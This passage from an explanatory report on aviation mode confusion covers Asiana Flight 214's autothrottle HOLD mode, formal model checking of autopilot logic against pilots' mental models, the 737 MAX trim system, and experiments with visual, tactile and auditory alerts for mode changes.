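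Selecting flight level change was not in itself a mode error, since the trainee seems to have known which mode he wanted but forgotten the altitude he had set. Leaving the levers at idle was a mode error, because it would have been safe in speed mode but was not in HOLD. The 777 did have the kind of protection he expected, which pilots called "wake-up". Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that with the flaps set for landing, the autothrottle would engage by itself once the aircraft had been more than 8 knots below its reference landing speed for a second. The aircraft fell below that threshold, which was 124 knots on this flight, about 20 seconds before impact. NTSB tests indicated that the crew could still have avoided hitting the ground by breaking off the landing 11 seconds before impact. Wake-up did not work in HOLD, but if it had, it would probably have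 prevented the crash.

### Why three pilots missed the change

The word HOLD appeared on both pilots' displays with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing it. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the NTSB found this "not surprising" because pilots often miss mode changes on the annunciator, especially unexpected ones. They look where they expect to find something they need. A pilot who has just selected a mode has a reason to check that it has engaged, but the trainee did not know that pulling the levers back would change a mode.

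The same expectation affected how the pilots monitored their speed. All three told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would maintain it. Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24.

Their belief was wrong, but it would have served them well on most flights. In *Understanding autoflight automation*, Hutchins (1999) notes that diagrams of an autopilot's logic can run to dozens of pages, mostly because of conditions that pilots rarely meet. He thought the full logic was probably too complex for even its engineers to understand easily, and that pilots had to rely on simplified models. "The autothrottle keeps the speed" is a good simplification, because wake-up worked in nearly every other mode. Earlier in the same approach, the autothrottle had returned from HOLD to speed mode by itself when the trainee selected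 vertical speed. A pilot could see this happen many times without learning that the autothrottle sometimes stays in HOLD.

Other 777 pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. NTSB investigators asked an Asiana instructor what would happen if a pilot pulled the levers back in flight level change, and he said they would move forward again when the pilot released them. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana crews in the simulator since 2006 did not know about the missing protection until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. The FAA pilot who was surprised on the 787 had 500 hours on the 777.

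Even a pilot looking for evidence would have had to put it together from several places. The annunciator showed the autothrottle's mode, the panel below the windscreen showed the selected altitude, and the engine display and lever positions showed the low thrust. The annunciator also still showed FLCH SPD, for flight level change speed. With the autopilot off, this label meant only that the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, would show a pilot how to pitch the aircraft to hold the selected speed. By then only the instructor's bars were on. The letters SPD stayed on the display for more than a minute while no automatic system was controlling the speed.

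The trainee might also have noticed the falling speed from the control column, which a pilot has to pull harder as an aircraft slows. Pilots normally adjust the trim to remove this force. The trainee had not done so after disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so Bramble thought a few more pounds would have been hard to notice.

The pilots were also busy. When the trainee selected flight level change, the instructor was waiting to extend the flaps. During the ten seconds the green box was visible, the instructor called out "speed", and the trainee set 137 knots and then asked for the flight director to be switched off. Later the pilots had to prompt the controller for a landing clearance and run through the checklist. Woods and Sarter describe this as a general pattern in which an unusual or fast-moving situation calls for more monitoring and communication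 just when people have the least time for either. The NTSB also found that fatigue had probably affected the crew's performance.

When two people give instructions to one machine, each can lose track of what the other has done. Asiana's procedures required the trainee to announce that he was selecting flight level change, but he did not, so the instructor had to notice the selection himself while attending to the flaps. Bramble thought the training flight had blurred their roles, since the instructor was taking more initiative than a monitoring pilot normally would and the trainee was deferring to him.

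The pilots lost another chance to recover because of how they handled the flight directors. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off on a visual approach and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this practice. The instructor remembered following it, but the flight data showed that he had turned off only the trainee's flight director. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once, even for a moment, would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode and restored automatic speed control, perhaps without the instructor knowing that it had been lost.

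### Interface, complexity or training?

According to the NTSB's probable cause, the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, monitored the speed poorly and broke off the landing too late. The contributing factors included complex automation that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Boeing held the crew solely responsible and said that all the aircraft's systems were "functioning as expected", according to Claims Journal (2014). AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault but also blamed inconsistent automation logic and an inadequate warning. Boeing's statement about the systems does not rule out an automation surprise, since the machine in such cases is by definition working as designed.

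Those who blame the interface argue that it shows users too little of what the automation is doing. Woods and Sarter cite Norman's 1990 point that automation can compensate for a problem without any sign that it is doing so. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot may counteract the uneven lift until it can do no more, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that the aircraft was taking more and more effort to control. Woods and Sarter also distinguish between data that is available and data that a busy person can interpret. A good display, in their view, helps pilots notice things they were not looking for.

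Some researchers have debated what should count as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to challenge a narrow definition. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) sees some value in the question but thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface conveys. He wants the interface to show, among other things, the automation's state, its targets, its limitations in reaching them, any boundary it is approaching and how the crew can intervene. On Flight 214, the displays showed the state (HOLD) and the target (137 knots), but the crew had to know for themselves that the autothrottle was not controlling speed to that target and would not respond to low speed.

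Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", visual and tactile, to the falling speed and the wrong thrust. That is true, and the cues gave the crew enough data to save the aircraft, but this doesn't show that the data was easy to interpret in the time they had. A better objection is that the trainee might have read a more noticeable HOLD label and still trusted the autothrottle. He told investigators that it made no difference whether he had selected flight level change, because the autothrottle was always working. This counts against highlighting the same label, but less against Mumaw's proposal to display the automation's limitations.

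Others mainly blame the logic behind the display. When the European Aviation Safety Agency evaluated the 787, it questioned whether one autothrottle mode should lack the low-speed protection of the others, because inconsistent automation had contributed to earlier accidents. Mauro and colleagues' results support the broader claim that complexity keeps pilots from understanding automation. The proportion of pilots who gave consistently acceptable explanations fell from 83 per cent for the radio beam to 29 per cent for a change of runway and 21 per cent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions. The last two depended on calculations inside the flight management computer that pilots could not see. However, Mauro and colleagues ranked the scenarios by complexity when discussing their results and gave no separate measure of complexity. Some pilots may also have been answering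 about equipment that their own aircraft did not have.

Boeing had reasons for making HOLD an exception. According to Cox, HOLD let a pilot adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, which had been necessary on older models. Bob Myers, Boeing's chief engineer for flight decks, told the NTSB that the company had considered adding wake-up to HOLD but judged the existing design less confusing. Wake-up would have changed the mode without the pilots' authorisation, and the autopilot and autothrottle would both have been controlling the speed at once. The objection about authorisation is weak, because Boeing had already accepted unauthorised changes from wake-up in the other modes. The objection about speed control is stronger when the autopilot is on, but it was off on Flight 214.

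A lack of complaints about the mode is poor evidence that pilots understood it. Boeing said it had received no reports of trouble with the mode in service, and its retired chief test pilot cited 210 million flight hours with the design. But the ground instructor who taught the Asiana trainee had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times. He called it an "anomaly" and warned his students, but according to Cox nobody at Asiana raised it with Boeing. Mauro and colleagues nevertheless doubt that designers can simplify automation substantially, because it has to handle a complex, changing environment with little help from the pilot.

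The same instructor's flight offers evidence for blaming training and discipline. Cox writes that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, that Asiana's training slides left it out, and that the simulator exercise demonstrating wake-up did not show when it would fail. Asiana also wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they had little practice flying without it. The crew could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD. The runway was in full view, lights beside it showed that they were getting low, and the instructor did not push the levers forward until 28 seconds after the speed fell below its target. Cox found this inaction harder to explain than the misunderstanding.

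More training would not necessarily have prevented it. According to Cox, the instructor had taught this trainee about the exception. Mauro and colleagues found that how well pilots explained the puzzles was not related to their flying experience, their experience with automation or the source of their training. They conclude that pilots need a different kind of training, one that teaches what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what happens when it reaches or fails to reach that target, but they did not test such training. Bramble considered over-reliance on automation difficult to correct through training, and airlines had limited time to try. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took "more time than we have for training people".

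Woods and Sarter were equally sceptical of telling pilots to watch the annunciator and call out its changes, since a pilot has to notice a change before he can announce it. This objection does not apply when a pilot announces his own selection. If the trainee had said "flight level change", the instructor might have seen the 3,000 feet on the panel and corrected it. But a rule to announce selections could not have made the trainee call out HOLD, because he did not know he had selected it.

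In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to address both training and design. It called for better 777 training on the autothrottle, including a demonstration of when the low-speed protection does not work. It also asked for a special review of how the aircraft controlled its speed, to help manufacturers make their interfaces more intuitive, and requested design requirements for a low-energy alert suited to the phase of flight. The existing alert, designed to prevent a stall in cruise, had sounded 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds later.

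## Can a design's potential for mode confusion be found before anyone uses it?

The FAA pilot on the 787 test flight discovered the gap in the autothrottle's protection by chance. Test pilots and simulator crews can try only a small fraction of the ways people, automation and outside events can combine. Since the late 1990s, researchers have therefore also used mathematical models to look for mode confusion. They model the machine and its operator's beliefs, and a program searches for sequences of events after which the two models no longer match.

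### Running two models side by side

A device is usually described as a finite state machine, which lists the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) uses a reading lamp as an example. The lamp is either off or on, and pressing the switch turns it on only if a latch inside the switch catches. If an engineer includes the latch in the description, the lamp always follows a rule, but a user who can't see the latch finds that the same press sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

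The user's mental model is a second, smaller state machine, which might contain only the rule that pressing the switch turns the lamp on. To compare the two, a program starts them together and tries every possible event. It records each new combination of machine state and user belief, tries every event from there, and stops when no new ones appear. It checks each combination against a condition the analyst wrote, and if the condition fails, it prints the steps that led there. Computer scientists call this model checking, and hardware designers already used it to find faults.

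*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) compares model checking with testing. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than any simple model does, but can fly only a limited number of scenarios. Model checking represents the pilot crudely but covers every scenario the model allows. Rushby recommends it as a supplement to experiments with people.

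The choice of condition is important, because a mental model is supposed to leave out details. A pilot may not need to know which internal mode is levelling the aircraft off, but does need to know whether it will level off. Degani and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, defined three kinds of disagreement that do matter:

- In an error state, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. If the lamp's bulb has burned out, the user may think the lamp is off when it is on.
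- In a restricting state, an action is available that the operator does not know about. This would be the case if holding the switch down also dimmed the lamp and nobody had told the user.
- In an augmenting state, the operator expects an action to be available when it is not, as when the latch has failed.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues listed design features that tend to cause mode confusion and that reviewers could look for in a specification. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives the list's six categories. The table matches them with familiar cases.

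| Design feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | At Strasbourg, one knob and one window served both path angle and vertical speed |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The 777's low-speed protection worked in nearly every autothrottle mode, but not in HOLD |
| Indirect (uncommanded) mode transition | A 737 leaves vertical speed mode to stay within its speed range |
| Unintended side effect | Adjusting the vertical speed on an MD-80 erased the selected altitude |
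| Limit on the operator's authority | An autopilot in altitude capture does not respond to a new altitude setting |
| Lack of feedback | Nothing on Degani's dashboard showed that the cruise control was engaged |

Rodriguez, Leveson and colleagues applied the list to the descent logic of a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's. They used that aircraft's pilot's guide to work out what a pilot would expect. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit begins, the system stops the descent and resumes it when the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears, but the annunciator shows the same mode throughout. They also found that two messages were inconsistent. "ADD DRAG" means that the pilot must extend the speed brakes, but "REDUCE DRAG" requires no action because the system will add thrust itself if the speed keeps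 falling.

Leveson's group at first hoped that the software specification alone would be enough to find design flaws that could cause mode confusion. After an incident in an MD-88 simulator, they concluded that they also needed a simple model of what the operator expects.

### How an MD-88 captain cancelled his own level-off

Everett Palmer of NASA described the incident in 1995. It was one of five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude during two-hour missions that twenty-two airline crews flew in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

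The MD-88's autopilot has a "pitch mode", which determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a selected rate, in IAS (indicated airspeed) it climbs at whatever rate maintains a selected speed, and in ALT HLD it holds the present altitude. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude instead of climbing indefinitely. Near that altitude, the autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. Entering ALT CAP disarms altitude capture.

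The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set the target altitude to 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture mode (ALT CAP), and ALT disappeared from the annunciator's list of armed modes. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot into vertical speed mode (VERT SPD) with nothing armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

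The captain's diagnosis was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, and his own adjustment had cancelled the level-off. He could not have prevented this by watching the annunciator more carefully, because nobody can read a label and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. Someone reading the annunciator carefully could still have noticed the problem afterwards, during the last few hundred feet of the climb.

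Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the pitch mode and whether altitude capture is armed. Six events can change them. The pilot can select VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD or press the altitude capture button, and the aircraft can come near the selected altitude or reach it. Rushby left out speeds, climb rates and the altitude itself.

The pilot's model is smaller still. It has a single variable, whether the aircraft is set to level off. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on, and pressing it again or arriving at the altitude turns it off. ALT CAP does not appear in it at all. The real autopilot will level off if altitude capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP, so Rushby required the following to hold at all times:

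*pilot expects a level-off = (altitude capture is armed) or (pitch mode is ALT CAP)*

A search program called Murφ, from Stanford University, found a violation in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture armed? | Aircraft will level off? | Pilot expects it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
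| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |

When the aircraft nears the altitude, the pilot's expectation is still correct, but changing the pitch mode would now cancel the level-off, a possibility his model does not include. Degani and Heymann call this a restricting state. If he selects vertical speed, it becomes an error state.

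Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the incident by hand and proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the autopilot enters ALT HLD. The captain's adjustment would then have changed the climb without cancelling the level-off. Rushby made this change in his model and ran the program again. The change removed the original problem but introduced another that Leveson and Palmer had not reported. A pilot who pressed ALT HLD partway through a climb would now disarm altitude capture without expecting to.

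Rushby therefore changed the design again, so that ALT HLD would only suspend altitude capture. The next run showed that a pilot who presses the capture button again during ALT CAP expects to cancel the level-off, but it goes ahead anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP. After that, the program found no errors in any of the seven states the system could reach.

The last repair is weaker than that result suggests. Rushby changed the pilot's model along with the machine's, so the imaginary pilot never believes that the ignored button press has done anything. A real pilot might well believe it, since the mental model Rushby began with has no ALT CAP mode to explain why the button had stopped working. Leveson and Palmer also warned that their remedy might conflict with other requirements or make the autopilot switch rapidly between pitch modes. Rushby did not know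 how closely his rules matched the real MD-88.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether altitude capture is armed. The program found many errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when altitude capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, none of the pilot's actions led to a disagreement.

### Looking for problems nobody has reported

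Rushby knew what problem he was looking for, but NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins tried to find unknown problems in a hypothetical but realistic flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired ones and calculates steering commands. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) describes the two halves of the project. Designers, pilots and human factors specialists would review a working model connected to a simulated flight deck, while automated tools analysed the same logic mathematically.

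In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) often began with a statement they thought was false, such as that the system could never enter a certain mode. When the tool produced a counterexample, they added it to a list of exceptions and ran the tool again, repeating this until it found no more.

One mode the researchers examined, ROLL, is a default that the pilot never selects directly. The system enters it when another lateral steering mode ends, so there are many ways into it. The researchers started with nineteen known ways and tried to prove that each one worked. They often had to add exceptions, such as a pilot pressing two switches at once. When they tried to prove that the list was complete, they found two more. None of the twenty-one was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had not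 listed them all.

Joshi and colleagues also worked out the side effects of pressing the flight director switch. If the mode labels on the main display are off, the press turns them on. If they are on, the press turns them off only if the pilot's own flight director was on, the other pilot's is off, the autopilot is disengaged and the aircraft is not flying too fast. Even the people who wrote the specification found such effects hard to predict.

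The pilot can recognize three of those conditions from the main display or an alarm. The state of the other flight director appears only on the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, because it changes what the switch does without any indication in front of the person pressing it. They doubted this one would cause much confusion. A similar dependence on both flight directors mattered more on Flight 214.

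The analysis could not determine which of these findings would confuse a pilot. Joshi and colleagues left that judgment to pilots and human factors specialists, and pointed out that many side effects are convenient. For example, a switch that turns the system on when a pilot selects one of its functions saves a step.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby had suggested checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against another aircraft to find what conversion training should cover. Barshi and colleagues did something similar with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. They compared state diagrams of the MAX's trim system with diagrams of the trim system on its predecessor, the 737NG. The 737NG diagrams represented what a pilot moving to the MAX would expect.

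Pilots trim the aircraft by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. An electric motor moves it when the pilot presses a thumb switch or an automatic system commands it. If the motor drives the nose the wrong way, the pilot naturally moves the column in the opposite direction. On the 737NG, that movement operates a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor, regardless of what started it.

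The MAX also had MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down during manual flight with the flaps retracted when the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the floor switch during its nose-down commands. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor if the autopilot had commanded the movement, but not if MCAS had. The cockpit displays did not show which system was responsible, so the pilot, like the lamp's user, could not predict whether a familiar action would work.

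Barshi and colleagues also found an inconsistency that a better display would not have removed. Moving the column against the trim always stopped a nose-up movement but only sometimes stopped a nose-down one. MCAS could also activate any number of times. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, paused for five seconds and could then start again. If the pilot did not correct each movement, the stabiliser could reach a position where the forces exceeded the pilot's strength, and there was no indication that this had happened. After the accidents, a redesign limited MCAS to one activation.

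In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis came after two crashes had shown where to look, but they argue that designers could use the same method during development. Their argument is reasonable because the change to the floor switch was deliberate and would have appeared in any accurate diagram of the system. It is less clear whether the designers would have judged the change dangerous.

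The trim logic also explains only part of what happened, because a state diagram of the trim system leaves out the other alarms and the communication between the pilots. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor set off the captain's stall warning as the aircraft left the ground, and several other alerts followed before MCAS acted. The crew did not know that MCAS existed. The captain still countered 21 activations with his thumb switch, but never mentioned doing so. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the trim enough.

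For this reason, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) propose a wider analysis in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. They adapt a hazard analysis method that can cover people, organisations and safety culture as well as software.

### Limits of the method

The published demonstrations used a known incident, hypothetical or partly invented systems, and an aircraft that had already crashed. They are good evidence that the method can find the kinds of design flaw that confuse pilots, including some that experts overlook, but they do not show how many of the surprises in airline service it would have predicted before an aircraft entered service.

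Someone also has to supply the mental model. Rushby thought a plausible model based on training materials would be enough to expose a bad design, without access to any particular pilot's mind. The 777 partly supports him. An analyst who built a pilot's model from Boeing's manual and Asiana's training slides would probably have included the rule that the autothrottle always maintains the speed. Comparing that model with the real autothrottle would have produced HOLD as a counterexample. But the trainee on Flight 214 also relied on what he remembered of the A320, and an analyst working from 777 documents would not have known to include that. The widely varying answers to Mauro and colleagues' puzzles also suggest that pilots of similar aircraft do not all share one model.

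Rushby's repaired autopilot had seven states, but every additional on-off variable can double the total, so twenty allow about a million combinations and thirty about a billion. Rushby wrote in 2002 that programs routinely searched tens of millions of states, and often vastly more with methods that handle many states at once. Numerical quantities are a bigger problem, because an altitude recorded to the nearest foot, up to 40,000 feet, multiplies the total by 40,000.

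Rushby avoided this by replacing the altitude with two events, "near" and "arrived". His model can therefore show that altitude capture is still armed after the pilot's adjustment, but not whether an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute has enough room to level off. The flight guidance system was a convenient subject because its logic consisted almost entirely of on-off settings and short lists of modes. The descent profiles that gave pilots the most trouble in Sarter and Woods's survey depend on continuous calculations of speed, distance and height, which are much harder to search exhaustively. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to draw on the strengths of both.

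Finally, a clean result does not guarantee that people will notice a mode change. Rushby's forgetful pilot made no errors because he checked the light before every action, which real pilots do not do. Rushby wrote that his approach could not address excessive demands on an operator's attention. Joshi and colleagues proved that every combination of modes in their flight guidance system would produce a different display. The 777's separate labels for IDLE and HOLD would have passed such a test, but they did not help the crew of Flight 214.

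## Which signals make operators notice that the mode has changed?

None of the three pilots on Flight 214 remembered seeing the green box that marked the change to HOLD. Researchers have tried to make such changes easier to notice with brighter labels, coloured borders, lights at the edge of vision, vibration and sound. Their experiments mostly measured whether people noticed a change, and helping people understand the change is a separate problem for display designers.

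### Why a changed label is easy to miss

A pilot has to look straight at a mode label to read it, because sharp vision covers only a small area at the centre of gaze. Peripheral vision picks up movement and changes in brightness well, but not small letters. If a label changes while the pilot is reading the airspeed, the change is over in an instant. When the pilot next looks at the annunciator, the new label looks ordinary, so the pilot has to remember the previous one to notice the change.

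*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 experiments in realistic flight simulators. On average, pilots missed 32 per cent of unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light in the cockpit. Wickens and colleagues concluded that people are poor at noticing changes that are unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of gaze. An uncommanded mode change often meets all three conditions.

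They also used a computer model of where people look, which they had fitted to an earlier experiment with simulated annunciator changes. The model matched that experiment best if people looked at two places a second and missed any change they had not looked at within 7.5 seconds. The 7.5-second limit is an assumption that fitted the data, not a measurement, but it may explain why a temporary box can fail. The box helps a pilot who looks at the annunciator while the box is showing, but it disappears after ten seconds, and then nothing shows that the label has changed.

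### Putting the signal where pilots already look

Boeing's researchers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes go undetected even with the box. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) blame this kind of failure partly on the annunciator's position. Pilots learn to scan the airspeed, altitude and heading, but the mode labels are elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore drew a green border around whichever of these values the active mode was controlling.

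Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched a recorded Boeing 777 approach with and without the borders. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the annunciator. On average, they called out 3.5 mode changes with the standard display and 4.8 with the borders. The approach contained six mode changes if each changed label counts once, so they missed about 40 per cent with the standard display and 20 per cent with the borders.

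The participants knew they were supposed to watch the annunciator, and they may have remembered some of the changes when they watched the approach a second time. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the border's position from that of adding a large green rectangle to the display. Li and colleagues warn that a signal conspicuous enough to attract a pilot's eye can also draw it away from something more important.

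### Peripheral lights and vibration

Nadine Sarter and her students tested signals that pilots could detect without looking at them. *Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) tested lights at the edge of vision, and *Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) tested a small vibrating device on the wrist. Sarter describes both studies in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. In each, flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. Their workload ranged from light, with the autopilot flying, to heavy, when they had to manage the automation themselves. They had to report uncommanded mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic, which sometimes coincided with a mode change.

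Sklar and Sarter's participants were 21 instructors who averaged more than 600 flying hours, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). A third had only the standard visual signal, a third only the vibration, and a third both.

| | Nikolic and Sarter: peripheral light | Sklar and Sarter: vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Signals compared | Standard annunciator; a more conspicuous annunciator; a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors | Standard annunciator; vibration; both together |
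| Difference between the signals for two kinds of mode change | Colour | Inner or outer side of the wrist |
| Detection | Better than with the standard annunciator, but pilots still missed a considerable number | 83 per cent with the standard annunciator, nearly all with vibration |
| Response time | Faster than with the standard annunciator | About two seconds instead of five in one case, and about one second faster for most other events |
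| Pilot reported the wrong kind of change | 1 of 576 changes | 7 of 168 changes |
| Effect on flying and on spotting traffic | No loss of performance | No loss of performance |

The 83 per cent is an average across easy and difficult conditions. Depending on workload and phase of flight, pilots with the vibrating device detected up to 40 per cent more changes than those without it. Detection cannot exceed 100 per cent, so pilots with the standard display must have missed at least 29 per cent of changes in the worst condition. That is close to Boeing's estimate, even though these pilots were told to look for mode changes.

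Sarter reports that vibration had its clearest advantage over light under heavy workload, when pilots detected nearly every vibration. She is comparing two experiments that had different participants but similar simulators and tasks. Pilots seem to have identified the kind of change more accurately with light, with an error rate of 0.2 per cent against about 4 per cent for vibration. The rate for light is a share of all 576 changes in that study, including those the pilots missed, so the error rate among the changes they noticed was slightly higher.

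Both studies probably overstate how well the signals would work in airline service, because the pilots expected mode changes and knew what form the signal would take. Sarter cites research showing that people detect a signal faster and more reliably when it comes through the sense they expect, and less well when it comes through another. An airline pilot might fly for hours before an unexpected mode change and would then have to distinguish its signal from everything else in the cockpit.

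### What weakens a peripheral light

The strip of light works because peripheral vision is sensitive to sudden changes, but it works less well when other things nearby are changing too. In a follow-up study, Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found that people missed significantly more signals that appeared among moving objects of a similar colour. Sarter notes that such backgrounds are typical of modern cockpit displays. The finding may also help explain the weakness of Boeing's green box, which appears on a display full of changing figures and symbols.

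Stress and heavy mental workload can also narrow the area in which people notice things, an effect known as tunnel vision. Pilots may be less affected because they have practice dividing their attention among several displays. But the effect is strongest when a pilot most needs the signal.

Peripheral lights worked much better on a simpler screen. In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues* (Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, 2009), 30 engineering students checked sums while acting as controllers of a space shuttle's water system. In half of the trials, a signal indicated that the water system needed attention. The students detected 83.3 per cent of the signals when they were small exclamation marks over a clock icon, 99.2 per cent when they were flashing green circles just above the sums, and the same proportion when they were vibrations on the students' fingers.

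The circles were about six degrees from the centre of the task, on a screen with little else to draw attention, and flashed for at least three seconds. The students also had to say after every sum whether there had been a signal. These conditions made the lights easier to notice, which may explain why vibration had no advantage. The experiment supports using peripheral lights on an uncluttered workstation, but is weaker evidence for using them in a cockpit.

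### What weakens a vibration

Pilots in Sklar and Sarter's study sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using for something else, such as moving the controls. Vibration from the aircraft could also interfere with the signal, according to Ohio State University. Later experiments confirmed that other sensations can mask a change in vibration, much as a flicker on a screen can hide a change in a picture. Psychologists call both effects change blindness.

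*Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task* (Lu and Sarter, 2014) tested whether people miss changes in vibration during simulated drone control. Twenty students monitored nine video feeds and wore twelve vibrating devices on their backs, arranged to match the positions of the feeds on the screen. In the vibration trials, one device pulsed for several seconds, and if its pulses became stronger, the student had to report a distant target. Sometimes the change coincided with "static", a brief burst of vibration from several or all of the devices.

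Without static, the students detected 85 per cent of the changes when this was their only task. They detected 48 per cent when all the devices vibrated at the moment of the change and 52 per cent when only some did. They had passed a training test with at least 90 per cent accuracy, so they knew what to feel for.

A second task, searching the video for soldiers and tanks, did not make them worse. When there was no static, their detection rate rose to 96 per cent with the second task. Lu and Sarter suggest that change blindness may therefore be a basic limit of perception, in which case giving operators less to do would not eliminate it. Bursts of static on the screen did not affect the detection of vibrations, which supports using touch signals when an operator's eyes are busy.

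Sounds may be more of a problem. *It's All in the Timing* (2020) reports four experiments in which surprise sounds or vibrations came shortly before a vibration signal. Both could disrupt the signal if they came less than about a third of a second before it. In a cockpit, a vibration signal could therefore be harder to notice when several things are going wrong and an alarm sounds at the same time.

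These results do not contradict Sklar and Sarter's, because their pilots had to notice a vibration starting on a still wrist, which is easier than noticing an existing vibration get stronger. The drone experiment is mainly a reason not to give each mode its own continuous vibration and expect operators to notice the change. It also suggests testing any wrist device in a vibrating aircraft, since a desktop simulator can't reproduce that vibration.

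Another way to use touch is to let operators feel their own mode selections. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, people using a text editor switched modes by keyboard or foot pedal, with or without a visual signal of the mode. The pedal reduced mode errors more than the visual signal did. However, the users changed the mode themselves, so a pedal of this kind would not alert a pilot to a mode that the autopilot had entered by itself.

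### Sound and its costs

Pilots can hear a sound wherever they are looking and whatever their hands are doing. Cockpits already use sounds for urgent warnings, and Sarter explains that designers make alarms hard to ignore because the events behind them almost always deserve immediate attention. Most mode changes don't deserve immediate attention, and at the earlier illustrative rate, a sound for every change would go off about 1,700 times a year. People who hear that many alarms without needing to act tend to stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

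Reserving the sound for uncommanded mode changes would still alert pilots to many changes they expect. To sound only for unexpected changes, the automation would have to judge what the pilot expects without direct access to the pilot's beliefs.

Sound also competes with the radio and the pilots' conversation. In a simulator study by Kara Latorella, which Hameed and colleagues describe, pilots made far fewer errors on listening tasks when an interrupting air traffic control instruction appeared as text than when they heard it. Interruptions that demand an immediate response also cause errors, whatever their form. Sarter cites an experiment by McFarlane in which people dealt with such interruptions promptly but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing.

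One compromise is to vary the signal with its importance, so that people can decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. Hameed and colleagues' lights and vibrations pulsed faster for more important tasks, and the students judged the importance correctly 88.2 per cent of the time. They had more trouble combining it with the location of the problem and how long it would take to fix, and got all three right for only 70.7 per cent of the signals.

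Designers can also signal through several senses at once. *Exploration of multimodal alarms for civil aircraft flying task* compared alarms during simulated take-offs and found that a combination of light, sound and vibration worked better than light and sound alone. This supports using all three for urgent warnings, but operators could still ignore them if they accompanied every routine mode change.

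### Spoken call-outs and a second observer

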